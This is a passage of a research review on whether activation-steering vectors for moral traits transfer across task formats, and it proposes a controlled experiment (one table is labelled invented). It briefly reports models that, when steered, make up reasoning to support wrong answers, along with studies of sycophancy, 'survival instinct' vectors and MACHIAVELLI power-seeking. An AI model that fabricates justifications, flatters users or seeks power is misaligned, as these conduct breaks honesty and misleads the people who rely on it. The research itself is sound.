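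Theories of steering often assume that a vector has the same effect in every context. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* assumes that the weights the model uses to recognise a concept are a multiple of the concept's own direction. From this it derives a straight-line relation between steering strength and log odds, so each unit of strength has the same effect on every prompt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) assumes that steering multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(αM(z)) and rescales the results to sum to one, where α is the steering strength and M(z) measures how much the vector favours that token. The log odds between two tokens then change by α times the difference in their M values in every context. Both assumptions can fail when the task format changes, because the later layers may respond differently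 to the same vector.

Even rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can greatly change the probability a model gives to an answer. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) tested this with 11 models and four multiple-choice datasets. For Qwen1.5-4B on science questions, the log probability of an answer differed by 2.49 on average between two wordings, or a factor of about 12 in probability. Steering to remove the difference between the two prompts' activations reduced this gap to 1.66 when applied a quarter of the way through the model, 1.06 halfway and 0.73 at three quarters. This supports the idea that differences in activations cause much of the difference in answers, as the approximation implies.

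The approximation describes small pushes around one prompt. The later layers can respond differently to a strong push than to a weak one, and g_B also varies between prompts within a task. That variation could explain why Braun's vectors shifted the answers to some questions in the wrong direction. Even if the log odds change as predicted, the choice may stay the same, because many choices in these games flip only at a threshold.

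### Different directions with the same effect

Two vectors have the same effect in a task if their dot products with the task's sensitivity direction are equal, even if the vectors differ in every other way. If that direction is (1, 1), the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) both raise the log odds by 2, although they are orthogonal. Two vectors of the same length that each have a cosine similarity of c with the sensitivity direction can have a cosine similarity to each other as low as 2c² − 1. For c = 0.7 that is −0.02, so two vectors can be almost orthogonal and work equally well.

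Two vectors that have the same effect in one task may have opposite effects in another. If the sensitivity direction changes to (1, −1), the vector (2, 0) still raises the log odds by 2, but (0, 2) lowers them by 2. So if two moral vectors work equally well in the Dictator Game, that is no reason to expect them to work equally well in other tasks.

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vector for honesty about hints transfers between datasets. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark attributed to a Stanford professor. The vector was the difference in mean activations between written reasoning that mentioned the hint and reasoning that didn't. In Gemma-3 12B, the only model where steering worked reliably, a vector built from the same dataset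 it was tested on raised the rate at which the model mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU (general knowledge), 10 on BBH (reasoning puzzles) and 6 on GPQA (graduate-level science).

When Nguyen and colleagues moved the vectors between datasets, a vector's effect depended far more on the target dataset than on the source. Across all three models, the effect of a transferred vector correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the target dataset's own vector, but at only 0.22 with the transferred vector's effect on its source dataset. For transfer between four kinds of hint, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.11. The high correlations are partly inflated because they compare results on the same questions. When Nguyen and colleagues used separate halves of the questions, they fell to 0.75 for datasets and 0.41 for hints, though the smaller samples also make these estimates noisier.

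Under the approximation, some settings are barely sensitive to anything the vectors contain, so changing the source task won't help there. A vector that has little or no effect on its source task may also still work on another. Vectors from BBH and MMLU had little effect on Qwen-3.5 9B on those datasets, but they had a positive effect on GPQA. However, the experiments don't include random vectors, so some of the apparent transfer might be an effect that any added vector would have.

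The vector from BBH worked on MMLU even though its cosine similarity with the MMLU vector was only 0.04. The two vectors came from different layers (3 and 10), so they are an imperfect example of two directions with the same effect. Vectors that Nguyen and colleagues trained directly to make the model mention hints allow a cleaner comparison within one layer. Their effects were similar to those of the difference-in-means vectors, although the cosine similarity between the two kinds of vector was at most 0.04 in absolute value.

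Cosine similarity is therefore a poor predictor of transfer. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) extracted vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a survival instinct, and measured how each vector affected the other six behaviours. Over 1,176 measurements in four models, the rank correlation between the similarity of two vectors and the effect of one on the other's behaviour was 0.29. It was 0.04 when both quantities were taken as absolute values. A low correlation makes sense because the effect of v_A on behaviour B depends on v_A and g_B, whereas cosine similarity compares v_A with v_B.

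Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other, which a similarity score can't show because it is the same both ways. When Opiełka and colleagues pasted an attention head's output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones, the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. In the opposite direction, the best result was 0.02. So although Sun and Zhang's vector from written dilemmas worked to some extent in games, we can't infer that a vector from games would work on written dilemmas.

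### Concepts that are readable but have no effect

Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from the activations, to check whether a model represents that concept. But the model may represent the difference between a generous act and a selfish one without using that representation to choose. The difference-in-means vector will then separate the two kinds of example well, but its dot product with the sensitivity direction will be close to zero.

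Opiełka and colleagues found this kind of separation among attention heads. In all four models, none of the five heads that represented concepts most consistently across formats were among the five that most affected the answer. When they pasted activations from one format into another, the heads that most affected the answer were again those behind the function vectors, and none were behind the concept vectors. So the models did not mainly rely on their most abstract representation of a concept to answer.

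Steering can also work when the logit lens cannot find the right answer. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, steered six models on 12 word tasks, such as giving a capital city or a past tense. In 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, steering worked although the logit lens could not find the answer at any layer. Steering failed where the logit lens could find the answer in only three combinations. A more flexible probe could read the answer in five of the 10 cases, so whether a concept is readable depends partly on the tool. This affects how much weight we can give to Zhang and colleagues' labels for "self-interested" and "fairness" features, which came from the logit lens, because a feature can influence the gift without making any recognisable word more likely.

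Across the four kinds of hint, Nguyen and colleagues likewise found no relation between how well a probe could detect whether the reasoning mentioned the hint and how well steering worked. Detecting altruism with a probe while a model plays the Dictator Game would be weak evidence that an altruism vector will change what the model does with a wallet.

### Layers and strengths

A vector may also fail because the researcher applied it at the wrong layer. Both the vector and the sensitivity direction change from layer to layer. In Raj's experiments, the best layers were 11 to 13 out of 32 in Llama 2 7B and 17 to 19 out of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. The best layers also depend on the kind of task. Llama 3.1 8B responded best at layers 12 to 16 for Raj's behaviours, while Nadaf's word tasks worked best at layers 2 to 8 in a set of models that included Llama 3.1 8B.

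Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, found a cheap way to narrow the search. They projected the positive and negative examples onto the vector at each layer and measured how well they separate:

d′ = (difference between the two means) / (typical standard deviation within each group)

In tests with five behaviours and three models, searching only the three layers with the highest d′ gave a median of 97% of the improvement from searching all 22. When vectors were both built from and tested on free text, the median was 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens the vector came from. But d′ depends only on the examples used to build the vector, so it can't show which layer is best for a target in another format.

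Strength causes a similar problem, especially if a task has more than two possible answers. Under the formula in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, a token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the steered distribution. Suppose an unsteered dictator gives $0 with a probability of 0.60, $50 (an equal split) with 0.38 and $100 with 0.02, and the vector's M values for these gifts are 0, 1 and 2. As α rises from 0 to 4 in steps of 1, the probability of an equal split goes from 0.38 to 0.58, 0.62, 0.47 and 0.26. It falls after α = 2 because probability shifts to $100. In a second task, where the starting probabilities are 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, an equal split is already less likely at α = 1 than without steering. Of these strengths, 2 would therefore produce the most equal splits in the first task but fewer than no steering in the second.

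In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) extracted 36 vectors for writing styles from answers to short questions, using the same persona-vector method as Sun and Zhang. They chose layers and strengths on that task, then applied the vectors to emails and summaries. Many styles weakened, particularly in summaries. Writing in the second person and organising text under headers transferred poorly in both models, but writing in the style of a tweet became much stronger. Some of these changes may come from the scoring, because different judges scored the two kinds of task on different scales.

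### Reasoning before the answer

The sensitivity approximation applies to a choice that the model makes immediately. If the model reasons first, steering can affect both the reasoning and the answer. Suppose a model playing the Prisoner's Dilemma concludes that it should defect in 80% of runs and that it should cooperate in the other 20%, and then follows its conclusion 95% of the time. It cooperates in 23% of runs. A vector that adds 2 to the log odds of cooperating in the final answer, but doesn't change the reasoning, raises this to 42%. If the model answered immediately and also started at 23%, the same addition would raise cooperation to 69%. Reasoning can therefore make a choice less sensitive to steering by making the model more certain before it answers. A vector could also work entirely through the reasoning. If it raised the share of cooperative conclusions to 60%, the model would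 cooperate in 59% of runs without any direct effect on the answer.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) shows that vectors from the activations just before a model's visible reasoning can change whether it calls an external tool. The vectors reversed decisions on held-out examples, though not all of them. An unrelated vector for true and false statements, from activations of similar size, reversed none, so the reversals are unlikely to come from a general disturbance to the model.

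However, a steered model's reasoning may no longer support its choice. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), models steered towards a wrong answer either made up support for it or gave an answer that didn't follow from what they had written. Hallucinations became relatively more common at higher steering strengths.

Steering throughout the reasoning doesn't necessarily help. On 512 arithmetic problems in *ChainSearch* (2026), steering at more points changed more answers but mainly increased the number that got worse. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, 22% of GPQA responses started to mention the hint and 16% stopped, which gave the net gain of 6 points. A vector that transfers well to an immediate choice could have a much less predictable effect on a model that reasons for several paragraphs.

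### Long interactions with another player

In a repeated game, the vector also changes what the other player does, which changes the prompt for the next round. Suppose a model's log odds of cooperating are 1 after the other player cooperates and −1 after they defect, and a vector adds 1 to both. The table shows how often the model cooperates in the long run.

| Other player | Without steering | With steering |
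|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 27% | 50% |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 50% | 69% |
| Copies the model's last move | 50% | 81% |
| Does the opposite of the model's last move | 50% | 64% |

The steering vector applies the same push in every round and against every player. A player who copies the model's moves amplifies the effect, because each extra act of cooperation encourages more, while a player who exploits cooperation dampens it. A vector from a single-round game could therefore seem stronger or weaker in a repeated game, even though its effect on each decision hasn't changed.

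There is little direct evidence on how moral vectors perform in long interactions. Ong and colleagues' agreeableness vector still raised cooperation over ten rounds, which suggests that steering can keep working after a short history of play. Longer games add more text that wasn't present when the researcher extracted the vector. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's games, much of that text would be the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", and the larger models' steady cooperation depended on those words.

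Steering may also work less well on long responses, even when the task involves no other player. Hundia and colleagues cite work by Braun and others in which steering lowered the quality of long texts or its effect didn't last. When Raj had models write free-form answers, some steered versions of Llama 3.1 never finished their responses, a failure that can't show up in a multiple-choice test.

### Vectors that do carry across formats

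Vectors can also transfer well between formats. Nadaf wrote eight templates for each of the 12 word tasks, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =", and tested vectors from each template on the other seven. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the loss in accuracy was below 10 percentage points in the tasks where steering worked best. The largest loss in that model was about 18 points, for translation into Spanish. The Gemma models lost almost no accuracy on plurals. These results use the best layer and strength, so a researcher who fixed both in advance might see weaker transfer.

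Nadaf's results look very different from those of Opiełka and colleagues, although both used antonyms and plurals. This is probably because Nadaf's templates all require the same word as the answer. Multiple choice requires the model to compare options and pick one, so the activations that lead to a correct answer may be different.

The form of the answer also stayed the same in the other successful transfers. Nguyen and colleagues changed the hint or the subject of the questions but always measured whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. La Cava and Tagarelli's vector transferred to Moral Stories in most models, and both tasks used lettered choices. Raj extracted sycophancy vectors from questions about politics or language research and tested each vector on the other subject, with two fixed answers for every question. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases. Where a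 vector had clearly worked on the subject it came from, its effect on the other subject was typically a little under half as strong.

When Raj switched from two fixed answers to free text, the results varied by behaviour. A judge scored each response from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
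| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy transferred in both directions. Steering away from refusal worked, but steering towards it did not. Hallucination increased with steering in either direction. Sycophancy might transfer better because a model can express it throughout a response, in its tone as well as its conclusion. Subbiah and colleagues similarly found that styles affecting a whole text were the easiest to steer, while rhyme and other local devices were among the hardest.

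Transfer also seems to depend on what the model can already do. In Nadaf's experiments, steering worked best on tasks where the unsteered model was already fairly accurate, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. Similarly, concept vectors could strengthen a concept that was present in the prompt but couldn't add one that was missing.

Zhang and colleagues' money games resemble Nadaf's templates because the form of the answer stays the same and the model can already name generous amounts. Moving from a game to a question about a lost wallet changes the kind of answer, so it is more like Opiełka and colleagues' move from open-ended questions to multiple choice. Even a vector that works in every money game may therefore have little effect on the model's answer about the wallet.

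## What experiment would settle the question

A single study could answer the question by extracting vectors from several tasks with the same method, applying each vector to all the tasks, and comparing the results with predictions written down beforehand. No published study seems to have done all of this for moral vectors, but researchers have already used most of these steps separately.

### Six sources and eight targets

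The researchers would extract a vector from each of six tasks: written dilemmas, the Dictator Game, the Prisoner's Dilemma with actions named "Cooperate" and "Defect", the same game with actions named "Circle" and "Square", a public goods game and the Ultimatum Game. For each task, they would run the model on several hundred prompts, once with the generous or cooperative answer appended and once with the selfish one, and take the difference between the mean activations. No prompt would describe the model as generous or selfish, so the vectors couldn't reflect those words. The Ultimatum Game answers would have to be the proposer's, because selfish and altruistic responders would both accept any positive offer.

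The researchers would then apply each vector to new prompts from all six tasks and to two targets that are not economic games. One is Moral Stories, without the norm in the prompt. The other is MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which the player picks from a list of actions at each step and can often get ahead by harming others. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes the benchmark's labels, which cover game points, power-seeking, harm to others' wellbeing and thirteen kinds of ethical violation.

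An early experiment in *Representation Engineering* (2023) came close to this last test. The researchers trained small adapters to push a model's activations away from immorality and power-seeking, using ordinary instructions as training prompts, and had Llama 2 Chat play 30 MACHIAVELLI games. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5, and it rose to 110.0 when the adapters pushed the other way. The less harmful version earned almost as many points as the original (19.4 against 19.5), so its lower immorality score wasn't simply a result of playing worse.

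In every target, the researchers would measure the average log odds L of the moral answer. The effect of a vector is

E = ½ [L(+α) − L(−α)]

Taking the difference between the results of adding and subtracting the vector cancels any disturbance that is the same in both directions. The two results are still worth reporting separately, since a vector may work in only one direction.

The experiment would add every vector at the same layers and with the same normalised strength, for example a tenth of the average length of the activations, as in La Cava and Tagarelli's experiments. Nguyen and colleagues chose a separate layer for each vector and note that they therefore can't distinguish the effect of the layer from that of the dataset.

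### The transfer ratio

Some targets are easier to steer than others, so the raw effects are hard to compare. The transfer ratio divides the effect of a vector from source A on target B by the effect of B's own vector at the same strength:

R = E(A → B) / E(B → B)

A ratio of 1 means the foreign vector works as well as the target's own, 0 means it has no effect, and a negative ratio means it has the opposite of the intended effect. To calculate the denominator for Moral Stories and MACHIAVELLI, the researchers would extract vectors for each from stories and games they don't use for testing.

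**All the figures in this table are invented.** They show how the results might look, as changes in log odds.

| Target | Vector from dilemmas | From Dictator | From Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary labels | From Prisoner's Dilemma, neutral labels | From public goods | From Ultimatum | Target's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written dilemmas | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
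| Dictator | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary labels | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, neutral labels | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Public goods | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Ultimatum proposer | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Moral Stories | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
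| MACHIAVELLI | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

In this invented example, the Dictator vector has a ratio of 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.8 for ultimatum offers and 0.6 for public goods, but only 0.07 for Moral Stories. The vector from the Prisoner's Dilemma with ordinary labels has the largest effect on its own task, but its ratio is 0.1 for the same game with neutral labels, so it would mostly be a vector for the word "Cooperate".

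*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure called retention, which is a vector's effect in a new setting divided by its effect in the original one. Retention would be misleading here. The invented dilemma vector has an effect of 2.0 on dilemmas and 0.4 on MACHIAVELLI, so its retention is only 0.2. But MACHIAVELLI's own vector has an effect of only 0.5 on MACHIAVELLI, so the transfer ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

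Yang and colleagues' results also show why a single overall score isn't enough. When they switched from English prompts to four other languages, difference in means kept 46% of its overall gain on Gemma-2-2B, while prompting kept all of it. The steered concept appeared about as strongly as before, but the score fell because steering did more than twice as much damage to the relevance and fluency of the answers in the new languages.

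The transfer ratio is meaningless when the target's own vector has almost no effect. If that vector has an effect of 0.02 and a vector from another setting has an effect of 0.05, the ratio is 2.5. Nguyen and colleagues' tables contain several settings like this, including nearly all those for their smallest model. The researchers should calculate the ratio only where the target's own vector has a clear effect, and report raw effects everywhere else.

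### Control vectors

Random vectors of the same length as the moral vector test whether any push of that size would have the same effect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's results show that three are too few. If a moral vector were no different from n random ones, it would still have the largest effect with a probability of 1 / (n + 1), so 19 random vectors reduce the risk of a false success to 5% and 99 reduce it to 1%. Some of the random vectors should come from real prompts. Yang and colleagues randomly divide the examples for a concept into two groups and compute the difference in means. The resulting vector reflects the kind of text in the examples but doesn't separate those with the concept from those without it. This is a stricter control than a vector of random numbers, because many random directions have little effect on a model.

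The experiment would include a steering vector for pleasant events with no moral content, like the one La Cava and Tagarelli used, to test whether pleasantness alone can produce the effect.

Another control vector should represent numbers. The researchers could have the model divide 100 seeds between two flower beds. Contrasting answers of 80 with answers of 20 would give a vector for larger numbers, and contrasting 50 with 0 would give one for equal splits. If either vector changes the gifts, offers and contributions as much as the Dictator vector does, the Dictator vector's effect could be explained without generosity. The researchers could also remove the part of the Dictator vector that lies along the seed vectors and test whether the rest still changes the model's choices.

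The hardest alternative to rule out is another moral trait, which Xu and Sun designed the competing-target test to address. They compared a vector for Kantian ethics with one built in the same way for utilitarianism, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 on both frameworks. Before the test, they decided that a difference of less than 1/12 would be too small to be useful. In three models, the difference was reliably below that margin for every extraction method and both positive strengths in the main experiment. Some pairs of vectors even produced identical answers. The direction that separates the two frameworks made up only 5–8% of each vector's squared length, and most of the rest was a general request to apply some ethical framework. The method can separate two targets, since vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone did separate the answers at a higher strength.

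Altruism and fairness need the same test. In the Dictator Game where each dollar given becomes four, researchers could build one vector by contrasting the altruistic gift ($100) with keeping everything, and another by contrasting the fair gift ($20) with keeping everything. They could then apply each vector to the responder in the Ultimatum Game. If both vectors move the smallest offer the responder accepts in the same direction by about the same amount, they probably both represent something broader, such as not being selfish.

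### Changes to the prompts

The researchers would swap the order and labels of the options in half the prompts, when they extract the vectors and when they test them. Otherwise, a vector could work by making the model more likely to choose the first option or the letter A. In the neutral Prisoner's Dilemma, "Circle" would mean cooperating in half the prompts and defecting in the other half.

The experiment would also need to control for number size. Half the dictator prompts would ask how much the model keeps, so that a more generous player writes a smaller number. The common resource game would provide a second check, because restraint there means taking fewer tokens. Changing the price of giving would distinguish equalizing payoffs from simply answering "half". Tasks with no other person, such as dividing money between two of the model's own accounts, would show whether the vector has anything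 to do with sharing.

The last control is a plain prompt asking for the trait, such as "Give weight to what happens to the other people involved." If neither the prompt nor any vector changes the model's choices in a target, the target is probably too insensitive to reveal transfer. If only the prompt does, the model can express the trait there but the vectors fail to produce it.

### Steering compared with prompting

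The plain prompt is a hard baseline to beat. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested steering towards 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Their score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how clearly the answer expresses the concept with its relevance and fluency. Prompting averaged 0.894, while steering with difference in means averaged 0.239. The comparison was fair to steering, since they chose the best steering strength for each concept on half the instructions and tested it on the other half.

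Newer steering methods have narrowed or closed the gap with prompting, but the standard method has not. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while a normal steering vector is applied with the same strength at every token. They trained an intervention whose strength varies by token. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 1.120 on AxBench, compared with 1.075 for prompting and 0.322 for difference in means.

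They also tested the persona-vector method that Sun and Zhang used for altruism on the same model, Qwen 2.5-7B, but for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. When its text was as coherent as prompted text, this difference-in-means method scored 34.8 out of 100 for trait expression, compared with 71.6 for prompting and 83.9 for the best trained intervention.

Whether steering beats prompting also depends on the type of target. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting was still the best method on AxBench, but a new steering method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. Personality and emotion are closer to moral dispositions than most AxBench concepts. But Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods and found that no form of activation steering expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing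 more side effects.

La Cava and Tagarelli offer a more intuitive measure for moral choices by comparing their vector with good deeds described in the prompt. In the models where each additional deed kept raising the log odds of the moral option, adding the vector had the same effect as 1.5 to 8.7 extra deeds, with a median of 2.8. But a description of someone's past is a weaker prompt than a direct instruction to act morally, so this doesn't show that steering works better than prompting.

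If difference in means fails to transfer, the problem may be the method and not the model's representation of morality. The study should therefore also test at least one trained intervention. A trained intervention has more freedom to learn the format of the source task, so it needs the same controls.

### Predictions

The researchers would publish their predictions before running any steered model. The next table compares the changes that the formulas for altruism and inequality aversion predict with those expected from two surface effects.

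| Test | Altruism | Fairness | Larger numbers | Equal splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: amount kept | Falls | Falls, but not below $50 | Rises | Moves towards $50 |
| Dictator, each dollar becomes four: amount given | Rises, up to $100 | Moves towards $20 | Rises | Moves towards $50 |
| Ultimatum responder: minimum acceptable offer | Falls | Rises, but stays below $50 | Rises | Moves towards $50 |
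| Common resource: tokens taken | Falls | Moves towards what the others take | Rises | Moves towards half the limit |
| Moral Stories: moral action | More likely | More likely in stories about fairness | No change | No change |

The minimum offer that Llama-3.1-8B accepts as a responder can go lower, since subtracting Zhang and colleagues' vector lowered it. A cooperation vector from either version of the Prisoner's Dilemma should also make the model more likely to choose the stag over the hare in the Stag Hunt, and should have no effect in Matching Pennies.

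If the steering vectors captured a general moral disposition, transfer ratios would be clearly positive in both directions between the games and the written dilemmas, and from the games to Moral Stories and MACHIAVELLI. The effects would also have to exceed those of every control vector and still favour the moral answer when it is the smaller number. The researchers should set a minimum ratio in advance. A minimum of 0.3 might be reasonable, though any threshold is a judgement about how much transfer is worth having.

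If the ratios are high among the Dictator, Ultimatum and public goods games but close to zero in Moral Stories and MACHIAVELLI, the vector represents a narrower disposition to share money. For this interpretation to hold, steering must also lower the amount the model keeps as dictator and not change how it divides seeds. If steering has only a surface effect, it pushes the model toward larger numbers or a particular label. The model would then keep more when asked how much it keeps, or choose "Circle" whether or not that means cooperating.

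Transfer may depend on the source of the vector. If the vector from written dilemmas worked everywhere and the one from the Dictator Game worked only with money, the model would have a general disposition that the Dictator Game doesn't capture. To claim that a vector doesn't transfer, the researchers should show that its ratio is reliably below a small margin, as Xu and Sun did for their frameworks, because a nonsignificant result could come from too few prompts.

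### How many choices

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in moral choices from 50% to 60%. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of independent choices needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80%. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 choices with the vector and 390 without. Six vectors and eight targets make 48 tests, however, and dividing the 5% by 48 to guard against chance results raises the requirement to about 830 choices per condition.

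Testing the same prompts with and without steering reduces the number of prompts needed. If steering turns 15% of the choices from selfish to moral and 5% the other way, the net change is still ten points, but a single test needs about 155 prompts. This design also shows how many choices the vector makes worse. Braun found that a vector that works on average can still push many individual answers the wrong way.

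These numbers assume independent choices, and 390 samples from one prompt are not independent. They give a precise estimate of what the model does with that wording and amount of money, and say almost nothing about other dictator prompts. With m samples from each of k prompts, the effective number of independent choices is

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two choices on the same prompt. Ten samples from each of 39 prompts make 390 choices, but if ρ = 0.5 they are worth only about 71. Even unlimited sampling from the same 39 prompts would never be worth more than 39 / 0.5 = 78. New prompts therefore help far more than new samples, and if the researchers read the probabilities directly, repeated sampling adds nothing.

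Rewordings of one situation are also not independent observations. Xu and Sun put their instruction before each situation and then after it, averaged the two results, and counted the situation once. La Cava and Tagarelli reused past deeds and decisions in different combinations, so they resampled the deeds and the decisions separately when calculating their uncertainty. In MACHIAVELLI, choices within one adventure depend on one another, so the number of independent observations is closer to the number of adventures than to the number of choices.

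### Actions, side effects and larger models

The main results should be actions: the amount, the move, the lettered option or the item from MACHIAVELLI's list. A judge can rate the accompanying text separately, without knowing which vector produced it. The two scores shouldn't be combined, because Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector improved the text while making some choices less forgiving.

The study should also measure how the vectors affect the model's other abilities. Nguyen and colleagues' vectors lowered accuracy by up to 7 percentage points and made repetitive or incoherent reasoning 2 to 3 points more common on average. In La Cava and Tagarelli's experiments, the loss on standard benchmarks grew from about 1% to 2.3% at the strength that best controlled each model's choices. The study should report such losses at every strength, along with the share of answers that name no valid option.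 For MACHIAVELLI, it should report game points alongside harm.

Nearly all the evidence on moral vectors comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Steering requires access to the activations, which limits the study to models with downloadable weights, but these now include much larger ones. Testing several sizes from one family would be better than testing unrelated models, because developers train their models differently. Nguyen and colleagues got reliable steering only in the largest of their three models, but with two families and three models they can't tell how much of the difference is due to size.

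At least one model should reason before it answers. The researchers could steer it only while it reads the prompt, only while it reasons, or only when it gives its final choice. If the vector works during reasoning but not at the final choice, they should check whether the steered reasoning mentions the other people's interests or just arrives at a larger number.
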